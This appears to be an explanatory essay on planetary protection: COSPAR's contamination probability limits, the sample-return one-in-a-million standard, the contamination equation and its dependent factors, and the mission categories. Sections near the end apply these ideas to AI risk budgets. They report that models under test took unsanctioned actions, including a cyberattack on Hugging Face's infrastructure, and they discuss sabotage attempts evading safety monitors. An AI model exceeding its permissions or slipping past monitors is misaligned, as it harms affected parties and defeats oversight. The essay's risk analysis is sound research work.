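In 1967 Norman Horowitz, who in 1960 had opposed an embargo on returning spacecraft, and two colleagues argued that the limits were too strict because microbes sealed inside a lander would almost never escape and would hardly ever grow if they did. Sagan and colleagues replied that they would not treat a small risk as zero when the stakes were very high, and that anyone who wanted to relax the standards bore the burden of proof. They calculated that a single microbe dividing only once a month could, if nothing else limited its growth, populate Martian soil as densely as Earth's in under ten years.

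Steg and Cornell raised a better objection in *Biological Losses and the Quarantine Policy for Mars*. They counted the data lost when an experiment fails as well as the loss from contamination, and suggested that the rules might then be too strict. Forward protection exists for the sake of science, so a lander damaged by sterilisation is the kind of loss the rules are meant to prevent. Contamination is still worse, because an agency can replace a lander but cannot undo contamination. Setting the limit at 1 in 1,000 implies a judgement about how much more contamination should count, but leaves that judgement unstated.

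Other critics, Bruce Murray and two colleagues, argued that the United States could relax its own standards considerably because the Soviet probe Zond 2 might already have hit Mars. Sagan and colleagues compared this to throwing away a lit match in a tinder-dry forest because the person ahead had just done so, when the second match might start a fire even if the first did not. They conceded that precautions are worth less if Mars may already be contaminated, but only in proportion. A 10 percent chance that the Soviet probe had contaminated Mars would reduce the value of American precautions by 10 percent, which is a poor reason to abandon them. They thought it would be more useful to send the Soviet Union batteries that could survive sterilisation.

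The meaning of the limit was also in some doubt. Harrison and North (1973), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models*, argued that the standard formula did not yield a genuine probability, because it rested on assumptions that conflicted with what scientists believed about Mars. Perhaps COSPAR only wanted the output of the formula to stay below a certain value. In that case countries could comply in good faith, but the output would be one index of danger among many, important only because an international agreement had adopted it. A government could not then weigh it against the cost of sterilisation or the value of a mission, and the main reason for wanting a probability is to make such comparisons.

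### A period that never ends

A fixed probability budget only makes sense if it covers a limited period. That limit was the period of biological exploration, which planners in the 1960s defined either as the time needed for a certain number of missions or experiments, or as a number of years. A 1967 forecast was for 64 flights towards Mars between 1966 and 2000, with crews to follow. COSPAR chose the twenty years from 1968 to 1988. According to a presentation on the National Academies website, people expected about 100 missions to Mars in that time. Dividing the budget evenly would have given each mission an allowance of 1 in 100,000.

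Far fewer missions flew, and 1988 passed without an answer to whether Mars has life. If the period had ended then, protection would have lapsed with the search unfinished. The current 50-year period avoids this because it starts at each spacecraft's launch. A spacecraft launched in 2026 must comply until 2076, and one launched in 2040 until 2090.

This is a sensible way to protect research that keeps going on, but it removes the limit on the total risk. Suppose five missions leave for Mars every year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of contaminating it. After twenty years they have used up the original budget of 1 in 1,000. The total reaches 2.5 in 1,000 after fifty years and 5 in 1,000 after a century, although every mission has met the same standard. To keep the total fixed, planners would have to allow each new mission a smaller chance of contamination than the one before. They could instead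 apply the budget to any 50-year period, but that would limit only how fast the risk builds up.

Few people had reason to notice the change, because COSPAR had dropped the general probability limit in 1984. The 50-year period remained in more specific rules. Under NASA requirements from 2005, for example, an orbiter had to stay within its limit on the probability of hitting Mars for 20 years after launch, and then have a 95 percent chance of remaining in orbit until year 50. A rule that grew out of a budget of 1 in 1,000 could therefore allow a 1 in 20 chance that an orbiter would come down between years 20 and 50. For the icy worlds of the outer solar system, the presentation gives a fixed period of 1,000 years, so a total for those worlds still has a definite meaning.

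### One in a million

The limit for bringing material back from Mars has a different origin. In 1999 John Rummel, NASA's planetary protection officer, drafted a requirement for a possible joint mission with the French space agency. The probability of releasing a single unsterilised particle 0.2 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) or more across had to be below one in a million. In 2011 the European Space Agency asked for a review of this requirement. Twelve experts produced the European Science Foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination*, which was published in 2012 and which Rummel co-wrote.

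The group traced the popularity of one in a million to American consumer regulation. A 1973 notice in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules, treated a risk below a certain level as "essentially zero" and needing no further action. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set that level at one in a million over a person's lifetime, apparently without consulting many experts. Other regulators copied the figure for chemicals, drinking water and industrial accidents. The group reported that it was "almost impossible to find a justification for" the figure.

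The regulators copied the figure of one in a million but applied it to different risks. The FDA uses it for the chance of getting cancer over a lifetime, whereas Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses it for the chance of dying in a single year. Over a life of 70 years, the British figure adds up to about a 70 in a million chance of death. Hospitals also use one in a million, for the chance that a sterilised instrument still carries a live microbe, a choice the US Centers for Disease Control calls "strictly arbitrary".

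| Event | Accepted probability | Counted over |
|---|---|---|
| Earth life contaminating a planet (COSPAR, 1960s) | 1 in 1,000 | All missions in the period of biological exploration |
| A living organism aboard a lander (COSPAR, 1964) | 1 in 10,000 | One spacecraft |
| Release of an unsterilised Mars particle | 1 in a million | One sample-return mission |
| Cancer from residues in food (FDA) | 1 in a million | One person's lifetime |
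| Catastrophic accident to a large airliner, all causes | 1 in a million | One flight hour |
| Large radioactive release from a new reactor | 1 in a million | One year of operation |

Aviation's number has the strongest basis of any in the table. European regulators began with the historical rate of serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes, which was about one per million flight hours. The aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, so the regulators required that systems in a new design cause no more than one per ten million flight hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, an assumption they acknowledged was arbitrary, and allowed each a probability of one in a billion per flight hour.

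Sagan and Coleman also divided a total probability among possible failures for Mars. But airlines fly so many hours that a wrong estimate soon shows up as crashes, and engineers can then correct the design. Nuclear regulators have less experience to check their targets against, but they can still learn from many reactors. A Mars sample return might happen only once, and a release could go unnoticed. The comparison with aircraft and reactors therefore shows that one in a million is a customary level of strictness, but not that anyone can tell whether a mission has reached it.

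The group nevertheless kept the figure. Rummel had originally chosen it because governments and the public already accepted it elsewhere, and because it was strict enough to reveal design and cost problems early. Those are reasonable grounds for a working target, but they have little to do with how much harm a release might cause. If a release were certain to kill everyone on Earth, a one-in-a-million chance of it would mean more than 8,000 expected deaths, which hardly anyone would call essentially zero. The limit seems acceptable mainly because experts believe a release would probably do no harm.

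### Limiting release instead of harm

The limit does not include that belief. Martian life could damage Earth's environment only if a sample contained a living organism that escaped, survived in very different conditions, multiplied, spread, and then caused disease or displaced life on Earth. Engineers can estimate the chance of an escape from the design of the spacecraft, but nobody can estimate the rest without knowing whether Mars has life and what it is like. The European Science Foundation therefore recommended a level of assurance, meaning the probability that a specified release does not happen, and stressed that this is not the same as an acceptable risk.

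The group illustrated the difference with Ulysses, a solar probe launched in 1990 with plutonium on board. A safety panel calculated that an escape of plutonium would add at most 1.5 in a million to a person's lifetime risk of cancer. The group took the chance of such an accident as below 1 in 100,000 and multiplied the two to get a risk of about 1.5 in 100 billion. For Mars, only the chance of an escape is available, with no estimate of the harm it would cause. A limit on escape still reduces the danger by a factor of a million, however large the danger was.

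This limit isn't directly comparable to the forward contamination limit of 1 in 1,000 for Mars, which includes the chance that a microbe grows there, because the limit for Earth covers only the release. The closest equivalent is COSPAR's 1964 limit of 1 in 10,000 for a living organism aboard a lander. By that comparison, the rules for protecting Earth are at least a hundred times stricter, and the gap is even larger because they count a particle from Mars whether or not it contains anything alive.

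The group also considered setting no numerical limit. It reviewed four versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious possible harm without waiting for scientific certainty. The strictest version forbids an activity until its proponents show that it poses no appreciable risk. Nobody could show that for Mars samples, so the mission would have to be cancelled. Under the weakest, uncertainty is no excuse for failing to regulate, but the group thought neither the public nor politicians would accept this as sufficient. The third keeps an activity below the level at which harm has appeared, but no such level is known for Mars samples. The group settled on the fourth, which requires the best available technology. It kept a numerical limit too, because the best technology available at a reasonable cost might not be good enough, and said that engineers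 would have to develop new methods if existing ones could not meet the limit.

### The shrinking particle

The group kept the probability at one in a million but changed the particle size it applied to. The original size of 0.2 micrometres came from standard laboratory practice, which treats air or liquid as sterile once it has passed through a filter that fine. A scientific workshop in 1999 supported that size by estimating that the smallest possible free-living organism was about 0.25 micrometres across. Biologists then found smaller ones. *Pelagibacter ubique*, a common ocean bacterium, can be as little as 0.12 micrometres wide, and some bacteria from Greenland ice grew after passing through a 0.1-micrometre filter.

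The group also decided to count particles that cannot reproduce on their own. If Mars had life like Earth's, it would probably have viruses, and perhaps gene transfer agents, which are virus-like particles that carry genes from one microbe to another. The smallest known virus is 0.017 micrometres across and the smallest known gene transfer agent is 0.03, so the group lowered the basic limit to 0.01 micrometres, one twentieth of the old one. Meeting the same probability now required far tighter containment.

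The group said that releasing a particle between 0.01 and 0.05 micrometres could be tolerable if engineers showed that they could do no better at a reasonable price and independent experts agreed. Releasing a larger particle was unacceptable under any circumstances. The tolerable range includes some virus-like particles of both known types, which reflects the group's greater concern about free-living organisms. The group thought the risk from viruses almost negligible because a Martian virus would need to find a suitable host. It also asked for regular reviews of the size limit, since biologists might find something even smaller.

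### Dividing a budget among AI developers

A limit on release could help AI developers for the same reason it helped the European group. It is easier to estimate how likely thieves are to steal a model's weights than to predict everything they might do with them. A developer could therefore set a maximum acceptable probability of theft for any model above a given capability threshold, the level of ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. This limit would not address harm that a model causes while running on its developer's own servers, or the risks of open-weight models, whose weights are released intentionally.

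Limiting each model's risk also doesn't limit the total risk from all models. If five developers each trained four frontier models a year for ten years, they would train 200 models. If each model had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a permanent catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18 percent. To keep the total at 1 in 1,000, each model's risk could be only about 5 in a million. A developer may therefore be right that 1 in 1,000 is a cautious standard for its own model, even if the combined risk from all developers is unacceptably high.

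Someone would have to divide the total acceptable probability, and each way of dividing it would create a bad incentive. Equal shares for every developer would encourage companies to split into several. Equal shares for every model would encourage them to make each model as capable as possible. If developers could draw on the budget until it ran out, they would have another reason to hurry. COSPAR faced a simpler problem because two countries were expected to fly most of the missions. It gave them 88 percent of the budget and kept a little for everyone else. Leading AI companies might welcome a similar arrangement, but newcomers would have good reason to object.

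Governments could each hold a share of the acceptable probability and divide it among their own companies, much as the Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for private missions. They would first have to agree on the total probability and on how to count attempts. Sagan and Coleman's figure of 60 landers shows how badly a forecast of attempts can go wrong. Governments would also need a way to tell whether others were exceeding their shares.

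Without that, each developer could argue, as Murray did, that caution is pointless because a rival is taking the risk anyway. Sagan and his colleagues' reply still has force. A developer who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that others will cause a catastrophe regardless should conclude that its own precautions are worth half as much, not nothing. But making an American lander cleaner did not make the Soviets more likely to fly a dirty one, whereas an AI company that holds back may lose customers, staff and investment to a less careful competitor, which could raise the total risk.

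## Estimating a probability nobody has observed

A limit of 1 in 1,000 is useful only if someone can work out whether a mission meets it. Nobody had observed what happens to an Earth microbe on Mars, so planners had no past cases to count. They split contamination into a series of steps, estimated the probability of each and multiplied the probabilities.

### The contamination equation

The National Research Council writes the equation as:

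Pc = N0 × R × PS × PI × PR × Pg

Pc is the probability of contamination. The terms on the right are:

- N0, the number of organisms on the spacecraft before sterilisation, which technicians estimate by counting spores
- R, the fraction of them left after sterilisation, which is 1 if there is none
- PS, the chance that an organism survives the vacuum, radiation and temperature changes of the journey
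- PI, the chance that the spacecraft hits the surface, which matters mainly for flybys and orbiters that are meant to miss it
- PR, the chance that the organism gets out of the spacecraft
- Pg, the probability of growth, meaning the chance that an organism delivered to the other world multiplies there

Strictly, the product is the average number of organisms that grow. This average must be much smaller than one to be close to the probability that at least one organism grows.

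Take a lander with 300,000 spores, the number allowed on a Viking lander before sterilisation. Suppose that nobody sterilises it and, to be cautious, set every other factor except growth to 1. If the probability of growth is 1 in 10 billion, the chance of contaminating Mars is 3 in 100,000, well within the limit of 1 in 1,000. If it is 1 in 10 million, the chance is 3 in 100, which is thirty times too high. Both growth values come from the National Research Council's *Recommendations on Quarantine Policy for Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus, Neptune, and Titan* (1978). The lower one applied to surface soil between the polar caps and the higher one to the caps themselves. The same lander gives these results with other values from the 1970s:

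| Probability of growth | Origin of the value | Result for the unsterilised lander | Within 1 in 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Extreme upper limit, 1970 | 30 organisms growing, on average | No |
| 1 in a million | NASA's choice for Viking | 3 in 10 | No |
| 1 in 10 million | Polar caps, 1978 | 3 in 100 | No |
| 1 in 100 million | Deeper than 6 cm, 1978 | 3 in 1,000 | No |
| 3 in a billion | Best estimate, 1970 | 9 in 10,000 | Barely |
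| 1 in 10 billion | Top 6 cm of soil, 1978 | 3 in 100,000 | Yes |

The 1970 values came from an earlier committee, which thought there was less than one chance in a thousand that the true figure exceeded 1 in 10,000. For Viking, NASA picked a value about 300 times higher than the committee's best estimate and 100 times lower than its upper limit. Because of that choice, NASA had to heat each entire lander. Heating cut the spore count to the equivalent of about 30, which lowers the result in the example from 3 in 10 to 3 in 100,000.

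Planners can estimate the chance of impact from records of past crashes and the chance of release from engineering models. But the National Research Council found little scientific basis for estimating the chance of growth. Between 1964 and 1978, estimates of it varied by as much as a factor of ten billion.

### A number given reluctantly

Some of that variation came from new evidence. The Viking landers detected no organic compounds in the Martian soil and found strong oxidants, which destroy organic matter. The 1978 committee concluded that no Earth organism could grow in the top few centimetres of soil between the polar caps. It couldn't rule out an oasis somewhere, but thought the chance "extremely low".

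The committee knew of no quantitative basis for turning "extremely low" into a number. But COSPAR's limit was a number, and nobody could calculate how clean a spacecraft had to be without one for growth. So the committee supplied its 1 in 10 billion "reluctantly", for that purpose alone. A footnote shows how it got there. An organism would need:

- liquid water (1 in 100)
- the ability to survive repeated freezing and thawing (1 in 10)
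- shelter from lethal ultraviolet light (1 in 10)
- suitable organic compounds (1 in 100)
- soil free of powerful oxidants (1 in 1,000)
- the ability to live without oxygen (1 in 10)

Multiplying these gives 1 in 10 billion, but that figure is valid only if the obstacles are independent, and at least two of them probably are not. The committee took the lack of organic compounds as a sign of how powerful the oxidants were, so a pocket of soil without oxidants might also contain organic compounds. In that case, the calculation counts one obstacle twice. Without the factor for organic compounds, the growth value rises to 1 in 100 million, and the lander in the example fails instead of passing. The committee did leave some margin for this, since it thought both factors were much smaller than the figures it multiplied.

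Its figures for Jupiter and Saturn show how easily adding another obstacle can shrink such a product. A 1974 estimate put the probability of growth there at 1 in 10 million, and by 1976 the estimate had fallen below 1 in 100 trillion. New information about nutrients and ammonia accounted for a factor of 10,000. The remaining factor of 1,000 came from adding an obstacle the earlier estimate had left out, the difficulty of growing in airborne droplets.

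No Mars mission flew under the 1978 recommendations, but they did affect missions to the outer planets. According to Sterns (1999), in *The Scientific/Legal Implications of Planetary Protection and Exobiology*, the new growth values meant that spacecraft exploring Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus or Neptune could meet the rules without any decontamination.

### The 1992 review

After COSPAR moved to mission categories in 1984, most missions no longer needed a value for the probability of growth. In 1992, a task group reviewed the old method in the National Academies' *Assessment of the 1978 Report* and recommended abandoning it. The group judged the probability of growth on Mars "so small as to be of no consequence" and thought further attempts to estimate it would be "purely subjective" until there were better data.

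The group worked through an example to show how little use the equation was. They combined the 1978 growth value with rough guesses for survival and release, and found that a spacecraft could carry about 100 billion microbes and still meet the limit of 1 in 1,000. On a fairly large spacecraft, that is 100,000 microbes per square centimetre.

The group's two conclusions are in some tension. People can reasonably be sure that a probability is tiny without knowing how tiny, but whether it matters depends on how many organisms it applies to, and a spacecraft may carry a great many.

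In practice the group did not rely on growth being negligible. It still wanted every Mars lander cleaned at least as well as the Viking landers had been before sterilisation, and it wanted any lander searching for living organisms to be sterilised too. Its reason was that instruments had become sensitive enough to detect single cells, so even dead microbes from Earth could spoil the search for life. Sterns also objects to relying on growth, because an organism that merely survives might still interact with native life in ways nobody can predict.

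### Multiplying factors that depend on one another

The same kind of calculation was also used for the icy moons of the outer solar system, where COSPAR required a chance of contamination below 1 in 10,000 per mission. In a worked example for Europa, a committee in 2000 multiplied seven factors for each of four kinds of microbe and got a total of 3.8 in 100,000, which met the requirement. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Spacecraft Missions* (2012) rejected this approach. Its committee thought that nobody could confidently estimate most of the factors to within even a few orders of magnitude, and that many depended on one another.

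Radiation is the clearest case. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 microbes survives the radiation of the flight, and 1 in 1,000 would survive the radiation near Europa. Multiplying the two gives one survivor in a million. But the microbes that survive the flight are probably the ones that tolerate radiation best. If all of them also survive near Europa, the true figure is 1 in 1,000, a thousand times higher than the calculated one.

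Dependence can also make the danger look too large. Microbes could get into Europa's ocean only if the spacecraft came down where the surface exchanges material with the water below. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of that, and the spacecraft carries 1,000 microbes able to grow in the ocean. The probability of contamination is at most 1 in 1,000, because the microbes all travel together and either all of them have a chance to reach the ocean or none do. But the equation gives an average of one microbe growing there, which looks like near-certain contamination. Removing nine-tenths of the microbes might hardly change the actual probability.

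The 2012 committee thought the chance of hitting such an area was the only factor scientists could estimate reasonably well, because it depends on geology. For the other factors, it recommended a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether current data indicate that the target lacks something all Earth life needs. This avoids multiplying one guess by another, but it still involves probability, because someone has to decide how sure to be before answering yes, and one mistaken yes can exempt a mission from strict precautions. COSPAR's current policy again uses probabilities for these moons.

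### What the calculation is good for

There is still a good case for using the equation. The National Research Council points out that a fixed standard of cleanliness, combined with a limit on contamination, implies a probability of growth even if nobody states it. If 300,000 spores are acceptable on a lander and the limit is 1 in 1,000, then, with the other factors set to 1, the probability of growth can be no more than about 3 in a billion, which matches the best estimate from 1970. Dropping the equation hides this assumption, so new findings about Mars don't prompt anyone to check whether it still holds.

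Some comparisons also remain valid when the growth value is badly wrong. If heating kills all but one in 10,000 of the organisms that could grow on Mars, it reduces the risk by a factor of 10,000, whatever the chance of growth. The equation may therefore help an engineer choose between heating the lander and improving its seals, even if the actual risk is unknown.

A guess becomes a problem when it is used as a single pass-or-fail figure for a mission. The 1970 committee handled this better than its successor because it gave an upper limit as well as a best estimate. NASA could then see how uncertain the estimate was and choose how cautious to be.

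### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a range assumes that the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that this matters most when the stated risk is very small. An expert who calculates a one-in-a-million risk has really calculated the risk on the assumption that the calculation is right. To get the overall risk, one has to add the danger in the case where it is wrong:

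P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the stated risk is 1 in a million, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument behind it is flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 100 if it were. The case where the argument is sound adds about 1 in a million to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 10 in a million, so the total is about 11 in a million. Refining the original estimate to 1 in a billion would only lower the total to about 10 in a million, because most of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

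A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though they know that lives depend on their arithmetic.

The flaw may lie in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. Sagan and Coleman's logarithm error was a mistake of calculation. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Lord Kelvin's theory was at fault when he put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity helps to keep the planet warm.

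Ord and colleagues' main example is particle colliders. Before a new collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One analysis put the chance of this below 2 in a billion per year of operation, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent, more than a million times the stated risk.

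Critics did find errors in the safety case for the collider. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of such risks, reports that one safety team gave an upper limit of 1 in 5,000 under one set of assumptions and called it "a comfortable margin of error". After the physicist Adrian Kent criticised the analysis, the team lowered the limit to 1 in 50,000 and withdrew its judgement about what was acceptable. When the collider had been running for five years, two other researchers found a gap in a central argument. The team had taken the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are safe, but if they were not, nobody would be alive to observe it. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year.

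An argument can be flawed while its conclusion is true, so the risk added by a possible flaw depends on how dangerous the activity would be if the argument failed. Ord and colleagues admit that this probability is the hardest term to estimate. In the example above it was 1 in 100. If it were 1 in a million, the possibility of a flaw would add almost nothing to the risk. They answer the worry that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil by noting that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so keeping hold of it seems just as likely to do so as dropping it.

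There is a plausible mechanism for contaminating Mars, since microbes do multiply in new places. Suppose there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the 1978 committee had badly misunderstood Martian soil, and that in that case the probability of growth was 1 in 10,000, the upper limit from 1970. The overall probability of growth would then be about 1 in 10 million, a thousand times the committee's figure, and the unsterilised lander would fail the planetary protection requirement.

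Ord and colleagues recommend supporting a safety claim with several independent arguments, so that if one fails the others may still hold. They also suggest having one team try to show that an activity is dangerous while another assesses it neutrally, and testing a method on smaller, more common accidents, where people can compare its predictions with what happens.

### Expert estimates of an AI catastrophe

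Most estimates of the probability of catastrophe from AI are far higher than one in a million, so a small chance that the argument behind them is faulty barely affects them. But many of them come with no calculation to check.

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Hubinger was supporting a colleague who had just quit, and that he added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger considered the current risk low, according to Maxwell (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, so his estimate is mostly about systems that nobody has built yet.

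Surveys cover many more people. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, says in its *FAQ* that it asked about extinction or similar outcomes in four different ways. The median answer was 5 percent for three of them and 10 percent for the other. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. The similar answers to differently worded questions are some evidence that the result did not come from one leading question, but they can't show that researchers are good at this kind of forecast.

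A forecasting tournament in 2022 compared specialists with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 6 percent among the specialists and 1 percent among the superforecasters. The two groups disagreed even more about AI.

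| Who | What they estimated | Median or personal estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | More than 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or something similarly bad from AI | 5%, or 10% in one wording |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
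| 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, any cause | 25% |

The estimates vary partly because some questions ask about disempowerment and others about death, and people can be disempowered without dying. They also vary because of who answers, since people who expect a catastrophe are more likely to attend a summit about one. But the tournament's two groups answered the same question, and their estimates still differed about eightfold. Nobody can score either group's forecasts for 2100 yet, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what other forecasters would say. This encourages careful thought about other people's views but doesn't show whose views are right.

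In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects to Hubinger's figure, arguing that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold, a software engineer, accepts that AI carries serious risks and that private probabilities can help people compare their beliefs. But he thinks the public will mistake the personal judgement of Anthropic's alignment lead for an expert measurement.

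He is right about where the number comes from. But without it, "serious risk" could mean 1 in 1,000 to one reader and an even chance to another, and those risks call for very different policies. A better remedy would be to publish the reasoning with the number, as the 1978 committee did in its footnote. Readers could then see that the committee had treated oxidants and organic compounds as separate obstacles, and could correct the estimate if they disagreed, which they couldn't do with only "greater than 10 percent".

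### What can be measured

A chain for AI might have four links: a developer builds a model capable of causing a catastrophe, the model tries to cause one, the safeguards miss the attempt, and nobody stops it in time. Developers can measure parts of this chain by testing what a model can do and by staging sabotage attempts to see how many their monitors catch. They also have some real cases. Nolan reports that models under test at Anthropic and OpenAI took unsanctioned actions in the outside world, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. A developer that counted such incidents, and the runs in which they could have occurred, would have an observed rate at which its models exceed their permissions.

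The chance that a model would try to take over if it could succeed is much harder to estimate. It corresponds to the probability of growth in the contamination equation. Incidents in which a model breaks rules to finish a task are relevant, but a model may do this without having a tendency to seek power.

The links also depend on one another, as radiation in flight and radiation near Europa do. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance of attempting sabotage, and a monitor misses 1 in 100 staged attempts. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of an undetected attempt. But a monitor, like a repair channel, may fail most often against the model it is meant for. If a model attempting sabotage escaped notice half the time, the risk would be 1 in 200.

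Copies of a model resemble microbes on one spacecraft. If a hidden training flaw makes a model dangerous, every copy has it, so running a thousand copies safely for a week is not a thousand independent tests. The earlier calculation of an 18 percent total risk for 200 models assumed that their failures were independent. If similar training made them tend to fail together, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be lower, but one flaw could affect many models at once.

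Ord and colleagues' suggestion of checking a method against smaller accidents is the most promising for AI, because smaller accidents are already happening. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asks its panel to forecast smaller harms from AI and losses from cybercrime, as well as a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The next few years should show which forecasters were right about the smaller events. That would be a fair test of their judgement about accidents and criminal misuse, but a weaker one for the risk of a model that behaves well until it is able to overcome human control.

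## Sorting missions and models by the caution they need

People who cannot estimate a probability can often still rank cases. In 1981 nobody knew the chance of contaminating Mars, but any biologist could have said that a Mars lander needed more care than a probe to Mercury. That September a team from JPL and a NASA contractor proposed replacing the general probability limit with such rankings. NASA took the idea to COSPAR in 1982, and COSPAR adopted it in 1984.

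### Why NASA gave up the general calculation

Under the old rule, every project except those bound for the Sun or Mercury had to calculate its chance of contaminating its target. *A Proposed New Policy for Planetary Protection* (Barengoltz, Bergstrom and colleagues, 1981) set out the objections to this rule. The chance a project was allowed depended on a forecast of how many missions would follow, and the chance it calculated depended mostly on the probability that microbes would grow on the target, which nobody could measure. By then, scientific advisers had put that probability so low for the outer planets that a spacecraft could carry a hundred times the usual number of microbes and still pass, so the calculation no longer constrained missions there. Some projects negotiated their own terms or asked for waivers. The method also ignored the organic materials in the spacecraft, which could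 confuse a search for the chemistry of life even if every microbe on board was dead.

The team proposed sorting missions by target and type of contact, and imposing controls only on the exceptions. It expected only missions to Mars and missions returning to Earth to face numerical requirements. Experts would translate their judgement directly into procedures, such as assembly in a clean room, without first turning it into a number they did not believe.

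*COSPAR Policy Development Process* (Stabekis, 2017) reproduces the decision that followed. COSPAR replaced the sentence about 1 in 1,000 with controls "in accordance with a specified range of requirements". It adopted NASA's five categories but not NASA's list of which worlds belonged in them, and would instead rely on the "best multidisciplinary scientific advice" to decide that.

The change let engineers look up most of a mission's duties as soon as they knew where it was going and whether it would land. But the list of worlds still relied on experts' guesses, which were now harder to see. Barengoltz and colleagues ranked Pluto with the Sun and Mercury as being of no biological interest, and wrote that only Titan among the outer planets' moons was of particular biological interest. The other moons included Europa, which many scientists now consider one of the most likely places to find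 life. Their proposal would have required paperwork but no contamination control for Galileo, a planned Jupiter orbiter. In 2003 NASA steered Galileo into Jupiter so that it could never hit Europa.

The old method would have made the same mistake, because it gave those moons the same tiny growth value as the planets. The team had also listed events that should reopen a ranking, such as new evidence that life might exist on a world. The real weakness was that, by default, a world scientists had barely seen got the same light treatment as one they had studied and found barren.

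### The five categories

COSPAR still uses the categories, with some changes to the wording and the list of targets.

| Category | Missions | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| I | Any one-way mission to Mercury, Jupiter's moon Io or certain asteroids | Almost none |
| II | Any one-way mission to Venus, the Moon, comets or the giant planets | Short reports, including where any hardware came down |
| III | Flybys and orbiters at Mars and, by default, icy worlds | Clean rooms, steering to avoid a crash, sometimes removal of microbes |
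| IV | Landers and probes at the same worlds | Counting and reducing microbes, and an analysis of the chance of contamination |
| V | Any mission that brings material back | The duties of the outward journey, plus containment if the return is restricted |

The boundary between Categories II and III depends on whether the chance of harmful contamination is "remote" or "significant". COSPAR calls it remote if the target has nowhere for Earth organisms to survive and multiply, or if they are very unlikely to reach such a place. Choosing between the two categories still requires someone to judge a probability, but only precisely enough to decide whether it is remote or significant.

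After American advisers recommended in 1992 that different Mars landers meet different standards, COSPAR split Category IV in two for Mars. IVa covers landers without instruments for finding living organisms, and IVb covers landers that carry them. IVb is stricter, mainly to protect the mission's own results, because such an instrument might detect microbes that came with it. In 2002 COSPAR added IVc to protect "special regions" of Mars. It applies to any mission that enters one, whatever its instruments.

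A special region is one where Earth organisms are likely to multiply, or where there is a high potential for existing Martian life. According to the National Research Council, COSPAR originally applied the first part of this definition to places where liquid water was present or might occur, such as hydrothermal areas. It now applies it to places with a temperature of at least minus 28 degrees C and a water activity of at least 0.5. Water activity measures how much of the water is available to organisms, on a scale where pure water has a value of 1. COSPAR has not identified any region under the second part, since nobody knows what Martian life would need. A spacecraft might also create a special region, for example by melting buried ice with its heat, and COSPAR judges such cases individually.

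COSPAR divides lunar missions into subclasses to keep a record of the chemicals they leave behind, not because anything might grow there. CETEX had a similar concern about lunar chemistry in 1958. Orbiters stay in plain Category II and file only reports. Most landers fall into IIa and must also list the propellant residues and other volatile organic material they release. Landers bound for the poles or for permanently shadowed craters fall into IIb and must list all organic materials on board that exceed one kilogram. Ice in those craters may preserve a long chemical history, and a lander's exhaust could freeze on top of it.

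### Icy worlds and the strict default

Europa never fitted the scheme well. The National Research Council reports that the committee that studied Europa in 2000 could not agree on how to extend the categories to it. COSPAR later treated Europa and Saturn's moon Enceladus strictly. It put several other bodies, including Ganymede and Titan, into a provisional class called II*, which required extra analysis before a final decision. Mission planners found this class confusing.

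The 2026 policy abolishes II* and reverses the old default. It now defines an icy world as any body that is massive enough to be nearly round and has an outer layer made mostly of water ice by volume. Every mission to an icy world starts in Category III or IV, and a team that wants Category II must justify it. COSPAR lists 27 known or suspected icy worlds, including Pluto. The list omits Umbriel, a moon of Uranus that *Thoughts on suggestions by COSPAR PPP to update the PP policy* (Neveu, 2024) counts as an icy world. Because the rule rests on the definition, a world that meets the definition should not be exempt just because the list omits it.

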